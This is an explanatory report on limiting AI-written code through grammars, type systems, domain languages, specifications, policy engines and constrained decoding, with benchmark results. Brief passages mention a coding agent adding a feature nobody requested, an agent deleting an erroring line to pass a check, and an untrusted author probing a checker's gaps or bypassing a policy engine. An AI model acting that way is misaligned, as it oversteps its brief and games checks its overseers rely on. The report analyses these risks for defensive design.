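# Formal Languages, Domain Models and Policy Engines as Limits on AI-Generated Code

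## What it means to restrict the code a model can write

Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, write programs in the same general-purpose languages that people use, such as Python, Java and TypeScript. These languages can express any computation, including programs that are broken, that an attacker can exploit or that wipe a company's records. Researchers and software firms have proposed narrowing that range with grammars, type systems, compilers, small special-purpose languages, mathematical specifications and engines that enforce written rules. These formal tools differ considerably in what they exclude and in how much anyone can conclude about the programs that remain.

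Take a shop with a rule on refunds. A customer who returns an item within 30 days of delivery gets the price back, and a manager must approve any refund above 200 euros. The shop asks a model for the part that works out the sum. In Python, four lines do it:

```python
def refund(order, today):
    if (today - order.delivered).days <= 30:
        return order.price_paid
    return 0
```

The task needs only two dates, a price and a comparison, but Python can do far more. The same function could open the customer list, send it to a server abroad, start another program on the shop's computer or empty the table of orders, and the Python interpreter would run all of it with whatever permissions the shop's own software has. Such additions need not be malicious. *Fragments* (Fowler, 2026), a set of notes from a retreat of software practitioners, describes a team that spent three days trying to find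 out who had requested a feature. No one had requested it, and a coding agent (a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps) had added it.

### How a model writes, and what can narrow it

A model writes a program one token at a time, a token being a unit of text that is often part of a word. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the request and everything on the page so far. The software around the model picks one token, appends it and starts the next step. After `return order.` the token `price` might get 80%, `total` 15%, and all other tokens together the rest. The probability of a whole program is the product of these steps:

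P(program | request) = p(t₁ | request) × p(t₂ | request, t₁) × … × p(tₙ | request, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The usual formula for turning a model's scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero. Many systems discard the least likely tokens before picking one, but they discard by rank or probability, not by whether a token makes sense in the program. Training and careful prompting therefore make bad programs rarer without ruling any of them out. A restriction rules some programs out by using software to prevent the model from writing them, reject them before they run, or block a forbidden action at run time. The programs a restriction lets through are its allowed set.

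Seven tools come up repeatedly below. A grammar is a list of rules for which sequences of symbols count as a program. Python's grammar, for example, requires a closing bracket for every opening one. A type system sorts values into kinds, such as dates, numbers and text, and forbids operations that mix them wrongly, such as subtracting a price from a date. A compiler translates a program into a form that a machine can run, and rejects programs that break the rules of the language.

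A domain model is an explicit set of the concepts, relations and rules of one field. The shop's would contain orders, deliveries and refunds, and the rule that each refund belongs to exactly one order. A domain-specific language (DSL) is a small language that can express only the concepts and operations of such a field. In a DSL, the shop's whole function might read `refund price if returned within 30 days`. A formal specification is a mathematical statement of what a program must do, which someone can use to prove the program correct. The shop's might state that the refund for every order lies between zero and the price paid. A policy engine is a program, separate from the AI model, that permits or denies requested actions according to written rules, such as "deny any payment above 200 euros that no manager has approved".

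### Four points at which a restriction can act

In constrained decoding, software blocks each token that would break a formal rule while the model is writing, so the model has to choose from the remaining tokens. After `return order.`, for example, the software could block any text that does not begin the name of a field in the order record, which would prevent the misspelling `order.prise`.

The shop can also limit the model to the refund DSL, which has terms for delivery dates and prices but none for files or servers. Code written in the DSL therefore cannot access the customer list, even before any check runs.

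The shop can also let the model write freely, which is called unconstrained generation, and check the finished program. A compiler or type checker checks the code, a test runs the function on an order from 31 days ago and checks that the result is zero, and a proof tool checks the function against its specification. If the program fails, the shop sends it back to the model or discards it.

The last opportunity to restrict the program comes when it runs. Suppose the function returns 350 euros and the shop's software requests the payment. The policy engine finds no manager's approval and denies the request. The engine doesn't need the source code, and it would treat a program written by a person the same way.

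*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies on improving the quality of model-written code, similarly sorts techniques by when they apply: before generation, during decoding, in a loop after generation, or in training. Decoding and the loop after generation correspond to two of the points above. Training is a different kind of technique because it changes which programs a model is likely to write without changing which ones are possible. The review has no stage for the running program, which is natural because it covers source code, but this omits the point that matters most when nobody trusts the code's author.

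The information available to a check depends on when it runs. While the model is writing, the software has only a fragment and must determine whether it can still be completed into an acceptable program. A check on the finished program covers all the code but not the requests customers will later make. The policy engine checks the actual request, including its amount and order number, just before the money moves. A cautious shop would use checks at all four points.

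### Sound and complete restrictions

A restriction is sound if it accepts only programs that are valid under the stated rules, and complete if it accepts every such program. Suppose the shop's rules require the function to return an amount between zero and the price paid, and forbid it from accessing any file, network connection or other program. The table below applies four restrictions to ten candidate functions. The "two-outcome checker" accepts only functions that compare dates to decide whether to return `order.price_paid` or `0`, and that use no local variables or loops.

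| Candidate function | Valid? | Python's grammar | Type check: result is a number | Filter on the letters "open" | Two-outcome checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Refunds the price within 30 days | yes | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 2. The same, with the branches swapped | yes | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 3. The same, with a variable named `reopened` | yes | pass | pass | block | block |
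| 4. Refunds the price within 300 days | yes | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 5. Always refunds zero | yes | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 6. Adds up the prices of the items in a loop | yes | pass | pass | pass | block |
| 7. Refunds twice the price | no | pass | pass | pass | block |
| 8. Returns the word "yes" | no | pass | block | pass | block |
| 9. Refunds correctly and opens the customer file | no | pass | pass | block | block |
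| 10. Refunds correctly and sends the order to an outside server | no | pass | pass | pass | block |

Python's grammar is complete but not sound here, because it accepts all six valid functions and all four invalid ones. The type check is also complete, but it rejects only one of the four invalid functions. The word filter is neither sound nor complete, since it allows the outside server and blocks a harmless variable name. Only the two-outcome checker is sound, but it rejects two valid functions.

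A restriction can easily have one of these properties without the other, since blocking everything makes it sound and blocking nothing makes it complete. Both properties also depend on the stated rules. If the only rule were "the result is a number", nine of the ten functions would be valid, and the type check would be sound and complete because it would pass exactly those nine. A sound restriction guarantees only that code follows the stated rules, so it can still allow code that is wrong for the shop. Functions 4 and 5 follow the shop's rules, but one pays ten times too much and the other never pays anybody.

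Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no algorithm can decide, for every program in a general-purpose language, whether the program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Any automatic check on behaviour that always finishes, however clever, must therefore block some valid programs or pass some invalid ones. Grammars and most type systems avoid this problem by checking the form of the text, which is decidable. A small language can avoid it by having no way to express the hard cases. For example, every function that the two-outcome checker accepts stops and returns either the price or zero.

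### The trusted base

A guarantee's trusted base is the set of parts that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. For the two-outcome checker, this includes the checker itself, the Python interpreter, and the definition of the order record. The record's definition matters because reading `order.price_paid` in Python can run hidden code if the definition is written to do so. The policy engine's guarantee depends on the engine, its written rules, and every payment going through the engine. If the refund function has the password to the shop's bank account, it can make payments without going through the engine.

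The trusted base for a proof of correctness includes the specification. *Formal verification*, an explainer by the software consultancy Thoughtworks, warns that a mathematically correct implementation can still produce bad outcomes if the specification overlooks an important requirement. For example, a proof that refunds lie between zero and the price would not rule out Function 5.

These restrictions are attractive because they can keep the model outside the trusted base. If the checker is correct, nobody has to believe that the model is competent or well-meaning. However, Fowler remarks that language models make it much easier to build the parser and tooling for a DSL, and the team must then trust any parser that a model built. Specifications raise the same problem. According to Thoughtworks, coding agents have begun to make specifications easier to write, but teams still have to review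 them.

### Three meanings of "safer"

People who call restricted code safer may mean that it works, that an attacker cannot exploit it, or that it cannot do serious damage even if its author is unreliable. Much of the disagreement about these tools arises because people cite evidence for one of these claims as if it supported another.

Code is functionally correct if it does what the task asked. Researchers usually measure this with unit tests, which are small automatic checks on chosen inputs, and report pass@1, the share of tasks whose tests pass on a single attempt. Grammars and type systems help by ruling out programs that could never have run properly. A formal specification can go further and cover every input, if it captures the task.

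A function can return the right sum in every test and still be open to attack. If the shop's software inserts whatever a customer types as an order number directly into a database command, the customer can type a command of their own. Ordinary tests seldom check for this. Kadam cites BaxBench, which runs real attacks against server programs written by models. The attacks succeeded on around half of each model's correct programs. In Kadam's own tests of thirteen current models, leading agents produced working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks of SusVibes, a benchmark built from real repositories. Correctness scores, meanwhile, are close to their ceiling. By 1 September 2026, the best system had reached 97% on SWE-bench Verified, a widely cited test of repairs to real software, although OpenAI had dropped the test in February because models had been trained on some of its contents.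 Restrictions that address such security flaws include type systems that separate raw customer input from checked input, DSLs with no way to write the dangerous command, and specifications that state a security property.

Policy engines and DSLs without dangerous operations limit the damage code can do. A limit of 200 euros on unapproved payments holds whether the function is correct, mistaken or malicious. But it doesn't ensure that the refund is correct, so the engine would still allow a payment of 199 euros to a customer who is owed 20. Grammars and ordinary type checks offer little protection against an unreliable author, since functions 9 and 10 are well-formed Python that returns a number.

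### How much code models write in 2026

Google put the AI-generated share of its new code at 25% in October 2024, 50% by the autumn of 2025 and 75% in April 2026, with engineers reviewing the result, as The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* reports. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, has put his company's share at "90%-plus". Thubron, in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written*, cautions that such numbers are not always comparable, because some firms count new code and others count shipped code or any work that AI assisted. Nobody has measured the share for the whole industry, as EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) notes. The closest figure comes from a survey by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools. Its respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025.

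GitHub, the largest host of source code, can count the pull requests that agents start instead of relying on surveys. A pull request is a proposed change that other people can review before it joins the shared code. According to @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*, a Japanese account of GitHub's yearly report of 28 October 2026, agents started 17% of pull requests in March 2026 and over 40%, or 110 million, in September.

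Human review has not kept up with the growth in code. Fowler repeats the main conclusion of the retreat's report, "Code generation is no longer the bottleneck — verification is", and one company's records give it some support. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's technology chief set a goal of doubling their output with AI within twelve months. The share of pull requests labelled as AI-assisted rose from near zero to about 90%. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times over its level in early 2025, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by people fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. The share reviewed automatically by AI rose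 from 19% to 84%.

In the same study, He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. They add that this measure misses defects, incidents and hard-to-maintain code. Their firm was also unusually keen on AI and set no limit on its use.

Evidence from elsewhere is weaker. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI repositories from 224 organisations. The human review rate for pull requests with traces of AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower than for other pull requests, but the gap disappeared when contributors were weighted differently. Some firms no longer regard the decline in human review as a problem. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the instructions that StrongDM, a maker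 of access-control software, gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

Developers may already be turning to stricter languages in response. According to GitHub, TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with a type system, was the main language in 35% of repositories created in 2026 that showed signs of agent use, and in 24% of those that didn't. @IT relates this to a preference for languages whose output is easier to verify. It also reports that agents choose TypeScript most often when nobody specifies a language, so part of the difference may reflect the models' defaults rather than developers' caution.

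## Blocking invalid code during generation or rejecting it afterwards

A team that wants only code that satisfies a given rule can block invalid code while the model is generating it or reject it afterwards. For the same rule, both methods allow the same programs. They differ in which of those programs the model is likely to produce, how much computation they need, and which rules they can enforce.

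### Constrained decoding step by step

Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, describe constrained decoding as a loop with one extra check:

1. The model computes its probabilities for the next token.
2. The software picks a token at random according to these probabilities.
3. A completion engine, a program that encodes the formal rules, checks whether the partial program plus this token can still grow into a valid program.
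4. If it can, the software appends the token and goes back to step 1.
5. If it can't, the software sets the token's probability to zero, scales up the others so that they again add up to one (renormalises them), and goes back to step 2.

In the earlier example, the model gave `price` a probability of 80% and `total` 15% after `return order.`. If the order record has no field that begins with `total`, the engine rejects that token. If it rejects nothing else, the probability of `price` rises to 0.80 / 0.85, or about 94%.

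The model marks the end of a program with a special end token, which the software accepts only if the program is already valid. Generation starts from an empty text, which can be extended into a valid program, and the software accepts only tokens that preserve this property, so a valid completion always exists. Mündler and colleagues add that an acceptable token is always available, because vocabularies contain all the common single characters. However, only programs that the model finishes are guaranteed to be valid. Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) note in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* that a model can keep opening brackets forever without breaking the grammar. In practice, a length limit then cuts the program off, leaving it invalid.

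### Why a compiler can't do the checking

If L is the set of valid programs, the completion engine has to recognise a larger set, the prefix language of L:

Lᵖ = { s | there is some s′ such that s followed by s′ is in L }

The refund function up to `return order.` is in the prefix language of Python because adding `price_paid` completes it. The same function up to `return )` isn't, because no continuation can make it valid. A compiler tests whether a text is in L, so it reports an error for both fragments and can't distinguish an unfinished program from one that can't be completed. Running the compiler on every possible ending isn't an option either, because there are infinitely many.

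Compilers also typically build a tree of the complete program before they check what it means, as Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025) point out in *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*. Enforcing a rule during generation therefore requires a second checker that works on fragments, and that checker becomes part of the trusted base. This is manageable for grammars, because many standard parsing algorithms read from left to right and stop at the first symbol that rules out every valid continuation. A simple pattern such as a date needs only a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, while nested brackets also need a stack to record which ones are still open. Type rules are much harder to check on fragments, as the next section explains.

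Tokens are a further complication because they don't line up with the symbols of a grammar. A grammar for code deals in names, numbers and keywords, whereas tokens are fragments that were common in the text used to build the vocabulary. Li and colleagues give the example of `({`, which is one token but spans two pieces of their grammar. A single symbol can also span several tokens. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small language whose operators include `bvand`, `bvor` and `bvlshr`. After the model has written `bv`, the parser hasn't advanced, because it does so only on complete symbols. A separate component, the lexer, tracks the characters of the unfinished symbol and narrows the options to those three. An engine that mishandles these boundaries is unsound. Li and colleagues criticise an earlier method for accepting long tokens that begin validly but end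 invalidly.

### Checking every token or only the chosen one

Many engines check the whole vocabulary before the software picks a token. They produce a mask, a list that marks each token as allowed or blocked, and the software picks from the allowed ones. Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, has 128,256 tokens, so each step can require a great many checks. The software can instead pick a token first, check it, and pick again if it is rejected. Each token has the same final probability as it would with a mask, because the rejected tokens drop out and the rest keep their relative odds, so the choice between the two methods depends on speed.

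Masks suit a fixed grammar, because an engine can do most of the computation in advance and reuse the results. Checking only the chosen token suits rules that are slow to check or that keep changing. Li and colleagues' rules change after each segment of the program, as new variables come into scope. In their benchmark, checking only the chosen token was more than three times as fast as two methods that compile masks. Competent models usually pick a valid token at the first attempt. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin and LeBrun, 2025) shows that, in its version of the method, the number of checks grows with the distance between the model's ordinary output and its constrained output, so stronger models need fewer checks.

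### How blocking tokens distorts the choice of program

Blocking tokens doesn't change the relative odds of the remaining tokens at any single step, but it can drastically change the relative odds of whole programs. Suppose a program consists of two tokens, and the first is A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1. The model continues validly with probability 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B. In the shop's refund DSL, A might be `if`, which is common in Python but which the DSL allows only in one rarely used form, and B might be `refund`, the normal opening.

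| First token | Model's probability | Chance of a valid continuation | Probability of a valid program | Share of the model's valid output | Share under masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 9% | 90% |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 91% | 10% |

The mask allows A because a valid continuation exists. At the next step, it blocks the continuations that the model would normally write 99% of the time and forces the model to choose from those it would write the other 1%. As a result, nine out of ten programs begin with A, compared with only about one in eleven of the valid programs that the model writes without the mask.

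Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, gave this problem its standard description. The ideal is to keep the model's own probabilities and restrict them to valid programs:

P(w | valid) = P(w) / (sum of P(w′) over all valid programs w′)

To write such a program one token at a time, the software would have to weight each candidate token t after a partial program s as follows:

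p(t | s, valid) ∝ p(t | s) × c(s followed by t)

Here c is the expected future grammaticality, the probability that the model would produce a valid program if it continued from that point without constraints. In the table, c is 0.01 for A and 0.9 for B. Masking replaces every nonzero c with 1. Calculating c exactly would require adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations, and there is no shortcut for this with a neural network because each token's probability depends on all the tokens before it.

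Park and colleagues demonstrated the effect with Mixtral, an open-weight model. They asked it for a binary string ending in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that allows `00000` and any string of five digits beginning with 1. Under masking, only 30% of the strings ended in 1. Roughly half the time the model began with 0, after which the grammar allowed only `00000`.

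The damage depends on how much c varies between the available tokens. If the chances in the table were 0.95 and 0.99 instead of 0.01 and 0.9, A's proper share would be 89.6%, and masking would give A 90%. Masking does little harm or good to a model that already writes the language well. The risk is greatest for a model that can barely write the language, which is also the kind of model a grammar seems most likely to help.

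That calculation assumes that the engine accepts every valid program. Engines for complicated rules often reject some valid programs. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) found that rejecting them can do far more harm than masking with a complete grammar.

### Generating, checking and retrying

The simplest way to avoid the distortion is to let the model write freely, discard any invalid program and start again. This is rejection sampling, and the programs that survive have exactly the ideal distribution above. If each independent try passes with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

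1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and the average number of tries is 1/p. In the example, p is 0.009 + 0.09 = 0.099, so the shop needs about 10 tries on average. Ten tries succeed with a probability of only 65%, however, and it takes 45 to reach 99%. No number of tries brings it to 100%, as *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) points out.

Longer programs are more likely to be rejected because each token is another chance for an error. Suppose a program has 300 tokens and each one is acceptable with probability 0.99, independently of the others. About 5% of programs are then valid, and getting a valid one takes about 20 tries on average. If the probability per token is 0.999, 74% are valid and the average falls to 1.35 tries. A modest improvement in the model can thus make retrying practical where it was impractical before, which is one reason to treat old comparisons of blocking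 and rejection with caution.

Retrying also works with checkers that need a complete program, so the shop can use its ordinary compiler, its tests, a security scanner or a proof tool without modification. Tests carry a risk that masking doesn't, because they run the program. If the function sends the customer list abroad, it may do so during the test, before the shop rejects it. A shop that doesn't trust the author has to run tests in an isolated environment without access to real data or the network.

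### Keeping the speed of masking without the distortion

Several groups have tried to combine the efficiency of masking with the faithful distribution of rejection sampling. Park and colleagues' own fix, ASAp, starts with ordinary masking and records the probability that the mask removed. After ASAp generates the A program once, its record shows that 99% of the continuations after A are invalid, and it lowers the weight of A accordingly. With enough samples, its output provably converges to the ideal distribution.

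In their tests, convergence was often slow, and on some problems the distribution had barely improved after 2,000 samples. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that ASAp has to encounter each error before it can avoid it, and the number of possible errors grows exponentially with the length of the program. Closer agreement with the model didn't reliably produce better code either. ASAp found correct solutions 38% more often than masking on a set of bit-manipulation problems, but 73% less often on a set of text-manipulation problems. Matching the model's distribution helps only if the model already gives correct programs a high probability.

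Later methods use computation differently. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* starts from a valid program, repeatedly rewrites part of it, and keeps or discards each change according to a rule that moves the results towards the ideal distribution. Lipkin and LeBrun generate several partial programs in parallel and weight them to correct for the distortion. Parys and colleagues return to rejection sampling, but their method, CARS, uses more information from each rejected program. It records where the program went wrong and every token the grammar would have blocked along the way, then subtracts the probability of these dead ends from future attempts. Accepted programs follow the ideal distribution exactly, starting with the first.

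Parys and colleagues compared these methods on 1,034 questions that a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, had to translate into SQL, the standard language for database queries. They counted a query as correct if it returned the right data.

| Method | Correct queries | Programs generated per question |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 52.5% | 1.00 |
| Plain rejection and retry | 57.6% | 2.06 |
| CARS | 57.8% | 1.11 |
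| Repeated rewriting (MCMC) | 56.9% | 10 |
| Weighted parallel programs (AWRS) | 56.7% | 10 |

Masking guaranteed valid syntax on the first attempt but lowered accuracy by about five percentage points. Plain retrying recovered the lost accuracy but required about twice as much generation, while CARS recovered it with only 11% more. The difference in accuracy between CARS and plain retrying is well within the noise, as expected, since both sample from the same distribution. CARS still fails when valid programs are very rare. On the harder task of writing test files for a database, no exact method produced 100 valid files in 2,000 attempts with the Qwen models tested.

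Estimating c takes less computation than discovering it by trial and error. Özgü and colleagues let the model write 1,000 programs without the mask and record which are valid. They then train a small predictor on the parser state, the lexer state and the next token, and multiply each allowed token's probability by the predictor's estimate. The mask stays in place during generation, so the output is still guaranteed to be grammatical. On 14 small grammars, their method came four to five times closer to the ideal distribution than masking did, measured by KL divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two distributions), and took at most 1.25 times as long. The SQL test covered only four questions, and masking remained better on one of them. The comparison also measured closeness to the model's own distribution rather than whether the programs were correct. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead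 trains the model with the mask on and rewards complete outputs, which should make openings that lead to bad forced endings less likely.

### When the model gets the error message

Coding agents rarely retry blindly. They run the compiler, read its error messages and revise the program, so the tries are no longer independent and the formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ no longer applies. The chance of success within k tries becomes

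1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₖ)

where each pᵢ is the chance that try i succeeds given everything that happened in the earlier ones. If a clear message about a missing bracket raises the chance from 0.1 to 0.5 and then to 0.8, three tries succeed 91% of the time, compared with 27% for three independent tries at 0.1. But if the agent has misunderstood the task and keeps patching the same wrong design, the later chances may fall to 0.02, and three tries then succeed only 14% of the time. In that case the shop would do better to discard the conversation and start afresh.

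Feedback also changes how far a passing result can be trusted. Suppose each independent try has an 8% chance of producing a correct program that passes the check and a 2% chance of producing a wrong one that passes. Then one in five accepted programs is wrong, however many tries it takes to get one. This ratio isn't fixed when an agent revises its code in response to errors. The agent may fix the real problem, but it may also just delete the line that caused the error, and it gets no feedback on mistakes the checker can't detect. If the author is actively unreliable, each error message also gives it information about where the checker's gaps are. Such a loop makes working code more likely, but it is a poor safeguard against damage unless the checker is sound for the harm in question.

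### Grammar engines and structured output

Developers seldom build the masking software themselves. The engines SynCode and XGrammar take a grammar and prepare masks, or parts of them, before generation starts. XGrammar is an option in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running open-weight models. Outlines, another engine, turns the grammar into an automaton. Biagiola and colleagues describe llguidance as a lightweight library that works at run time. Each engine guarantees that finished text follows the supplied grammar, but harmful code can also follow a grammar, as the earlier table showed for Python's.

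Speed depends mainly on how often the grammar changes. Long preparation makes each step fast but becomes impractical when every task has its own grammar (*Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, 2025). *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports an overall speed close to that of unconstrained generation, though its method also needs preparation for each combination of grammar and vocabulary. Masking can even save time if it leads to shorter output. In Özgü and colleagues' tests on small grammars, SynCode averaged 2.97 seconds per program, compared with 3.40 for the same model without a mask. For a grammar used thousands of times, speed is no longer a serious objection. The repairs can take far longer. On a full SQL grammar, ASAp needed about 84 minutes for one query.

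The software that applies a mask needs the model's probabilities at every step. In 2023 many commercial models didn't provide them, and *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) gives OpenAI's interface as an example. Providers have since begun to apply the constraint on their own servers, using a schema that the customer supplies. The schema is usually for JSON, a text format made up of named fields. According to *The Format Tax* (2026), structured output has become the default interface between language models and other software, including the tools that agents call.

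For the shop, a schema might require each refund request to contain an order number and an amount:

```json
{"order": 1182, "amount": 350}
```

The schema ensures that the shop's software can read the request, if the model finishes it. It doesn't ensure that order 1182 exists or that its customer is owed 350 euros. It helps limit damage indirectly, because a policy engine can apply a rule about amounts above 200 euros far more reliably to a field named `amount` than to a paragraph of prose.

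### Whether a forced format harms reasoning

Models often solve hard problems better when they write out intermediate steps, which a strict format may prevent. For example, if a schema puts the answer field first, the model has to output an answer before any reasoning. Studies from 2024 reported lower accuracy with structured output, and many developers concluded that constrained decoding was the cause.

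*The Format Tax* separates the effect of asking for a structured answer from the effect of enforcing it with a mask. Across ten models and four formats, on reasoning and writing tasks, most open-weight models lost accuracy when asked for a structured answer, whether or not a mask enforced it. The request caused most of the loss, and masking added only a little. This is compatible with the SQL result above, because a model already told to write JSON will mostly do so, leaving the mask little to block. Better format descriptions and worked examples didn't eliminate the loss. Recent closed models showed almost no loss.

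*Capacity, Not Format* (2026) attributes the difference to spare capacity. Sonnet 4.6, a mid-sized model from Anthropic, scored about 89% with or without a required structure, while Anthropic's smaller Haiku model lost 36 percentage points with one. Weak models tended to leave out the reasoning, and stronger ones made arithmetic errors. Even Opus 4.7, a larger closed model, fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, when it had to answer in JSON. A test that is easy for a model can therefore hide a loss of accuracy that appears on harder problems.

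Both studies recover most of the lost accuracy by letting the model reason before the format applies. *Capacity, Not Format* regained 80–87% of the loss this way for models with little capacity to spare. *The Format Tax* gets similar results either from a second pass that only reformats a finished answer or from models that reason at length before they answer. These were not programming tasks, but the method carries over easily to code. The software leaves the model unconstrained while it plans, then turns the mask on at the first line of the program. The plan uses extra tokens, and the shop's software must never run any code in the plan, because no rule has checked it.

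## Enforcing type rules during generation

Enforcing a grammar prevents only a small share of the mistakes that stop model-written code from compiling. Mündler and colleagues found that about 94% of the compilation errors six open-weight models made in TypeScript were type errors, and about 6% were syntax errors. The typical faulty program is grammatical but passes a number to a function that takes a string, or uses a name it never declared. Blocking such mistakes while the model writes could prevent many more failures than enforcing a grammar does.

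A grammar engine can't enforce type rules alone. Whether `order.total` is valid depends on how the program declared `order`, perhaps hundreds of lines earlier, and the context-free grammars that these engines use cannot record declarations. Earlier tools enforced parts of a type system. Synchromesh (2022) used a database's column names to guide SQL queries, and Monitor-Guided Decoding (2023) used type information to check the name after a dot, which would prevent `order.prise`. Mündler and colleagues later set out to enforce the type rules of a whole program.

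### Checking the types of an unfinished program

Their main example is a function that tests whether a piece of text is a whole number. The model has written this much:

```typescript
function is_int(text: string): boolean {
  const num = Number(text);
  return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

`Number(text)` converts the text to a number, so `num` is a number. `parseInt` accepts only a string as its first argument. The table shows five possible continuations.

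| Next text | Grammar | Type rules | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `;` | block | block | The bracket is still open |
| `ber` | pass | block | This makes `number`, a name the program hasn't declared |
| `()` | pass | block | A number can't be called like a function |
| `, 10)` | pass | block | The first argument would be a number |
| `.toString()` | pass | pass | This turns the number into a string |

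Without constraints, Meta's 34-billion-parameter CodeLlama model wrote `, 10)`, and the program didn't compile. With the type rules enforced, it wrote `.toString()` and finished the function correctly.

A checker called a prefix automaton makes this possible. It reads the program one character at a time, moving between states, and is built so that every state it can reach has a route to a complete, well-typed program. If a character leads to no state, the software blocks the token that contains it. Because the automaton reads characters rather than tokens, it works with any model's vocabulary.

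Each state records the unfinished construct, the names in scope and their types, and the type the current expression must have. After `parseInt(num`, the state records that the current expression is the first argument of `parseInt` and must be a string, and that `num` is a number. The checker must then determine whether an expression that begins with `num` can still become a string.

It does this in two steps. It first lists the types that the fragment could have without any further operation. Here that is a number, but if the program had also declared a string called `numText`, a string would be possible too, because `num` could be the start of the longer name. The second step searches a graph in which the nodes are types and the arrows are operations that lead from one type to another:

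number → (`.toString`) → function that returns a string → (`()`) → string

The search finds this route, so the automaton allows a dot followed by `toString`. It blocks the comma in `, 10)` because that would end the argument while it is still a number.

The graph has no natural limit because values in TypeScript have a member called `valueOf`, a function that returns the value itself, and that function has a `valueOf` of its own. To keep the search from continuing through ever more deeply nested types, the software skips most types that are more nested than both the starting type and the goal, unless they lead to a basic type it hasn't seen yet. This makes the search incomplete, since it can miss a valid route. The search is still sound, meaning it never reports a route that doesn't exist, because every arrow is an operation the language permits and simple values such as `0` or `""` can fill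 any missing arguments.

Rules about whole functions work similarly. DeepSeek Coder 33B wrote a loop that finds and returns a number's largest divisor, but the function returned nothing if the loop found none, as happens with negative numbers. TypeScript's rules require a return value on every path. The automaton prevented the function from ending there, and the model added `return 1;` after the loop.

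The soundness proof covers a small core language, which Mündler and colleagues then extended to a large part of TypeScript. Their checker has 11,249 lines of Python, compared with more than 427,000 lines in the official compiler. It supports features such as loops, arrays, maps and anonymous functions. It does not support user-defined classes or types, most imports, or calls to functions defined later in the file. They deliberately made it stricter than TypeScript in a few places. For example, it requires type annotations on every function's parameters and return value, because models often produced errors when they left these out.

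### Results when only failing programs are constrained

Mündler and colleagues tested six models with 2 to 34 billion parameters: three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, plus CodeLlama 34B, DeepSeek Coder 33B and Qwen2.5 32B. The tasks came from TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming exercises with unit tests. The models wrote functions from a description (synthesis), translated them from Python, or repaired programs that failed to compile, using the compiler's error message.

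In synthesis, type constraints reduced the number of programs with compiler errors by 74.8% on HumanEval and 56.0% on MBPP. A perfect grammar checker would have reduced it by only 9.0% and 4.8%. Gains in functional correctness were much smaller, since a program that compiles can still be wrong. Pass@1 rose by a relative 3.5% on average in synthesis and 5.0% in translation. For Qwen2.5 32B, the strongest model, it rose from 79.6% to 81.8% on HumanEval and from 76.3% to 76.6% on MBPP. The relative gain in repair was larger, at 37%, partly because the starting scores were low. Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, rose from 11.6% to 20.9% on HumanEval repairs.

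Enforcing type rules raised the median time to generate a program by 39% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP. The software checked only the token it had picked, and in a test with Gemma 2 2B the first pick was valid 99.4% of the time. Checking the entire vocabulary at every step took more than five minutes on every task.

A sound checker should have eliminated nearly all compiler errors, and many of those that remained came from unfinished programs. In one case, CodeLlama 34B was about to call `.sort` on a number. The checker blocked the call, so the model wrote `.toString` instead and kept adding operations to the same expression until it reached the 1,000-token limit.

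### Results when every program is constrained

In June 2026, Biagiola and colleagues published a larger test of the same tool on the same six models. They generated about 57,000 programs for HumanEval and, using only the weakest and strongest models, 47,000 for MBPP. They ran each setting ten times at three temperatures. Temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens, and a setting of 0.1 keeps it close to the most likely ones.

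Unconstrained generation had higher functional correctness than constrained generation in all 24 combinations of model, benchmark and temperature, and the difference was statistically significant in 22. The largest gap on HumanEval was for Qwen2.5 32B at temperature 0.1, where the model solved 82.3% of tasks without constraints and 72.3% with them.

The same model's programs also compiled less often with the method (90.9%) than without it (98.1%), although the method is meant to guarantee that programs compile. About seven of the ten lost percentage points therefore come from additional programs that didn't compile, including unfinished ones, and the other three from programs that compiled but gave wrong results. Around 3.5% of the constrained programs ran out of tokens or time, while almost none of the unconstrained ones did. The checker also crashed on some programs.

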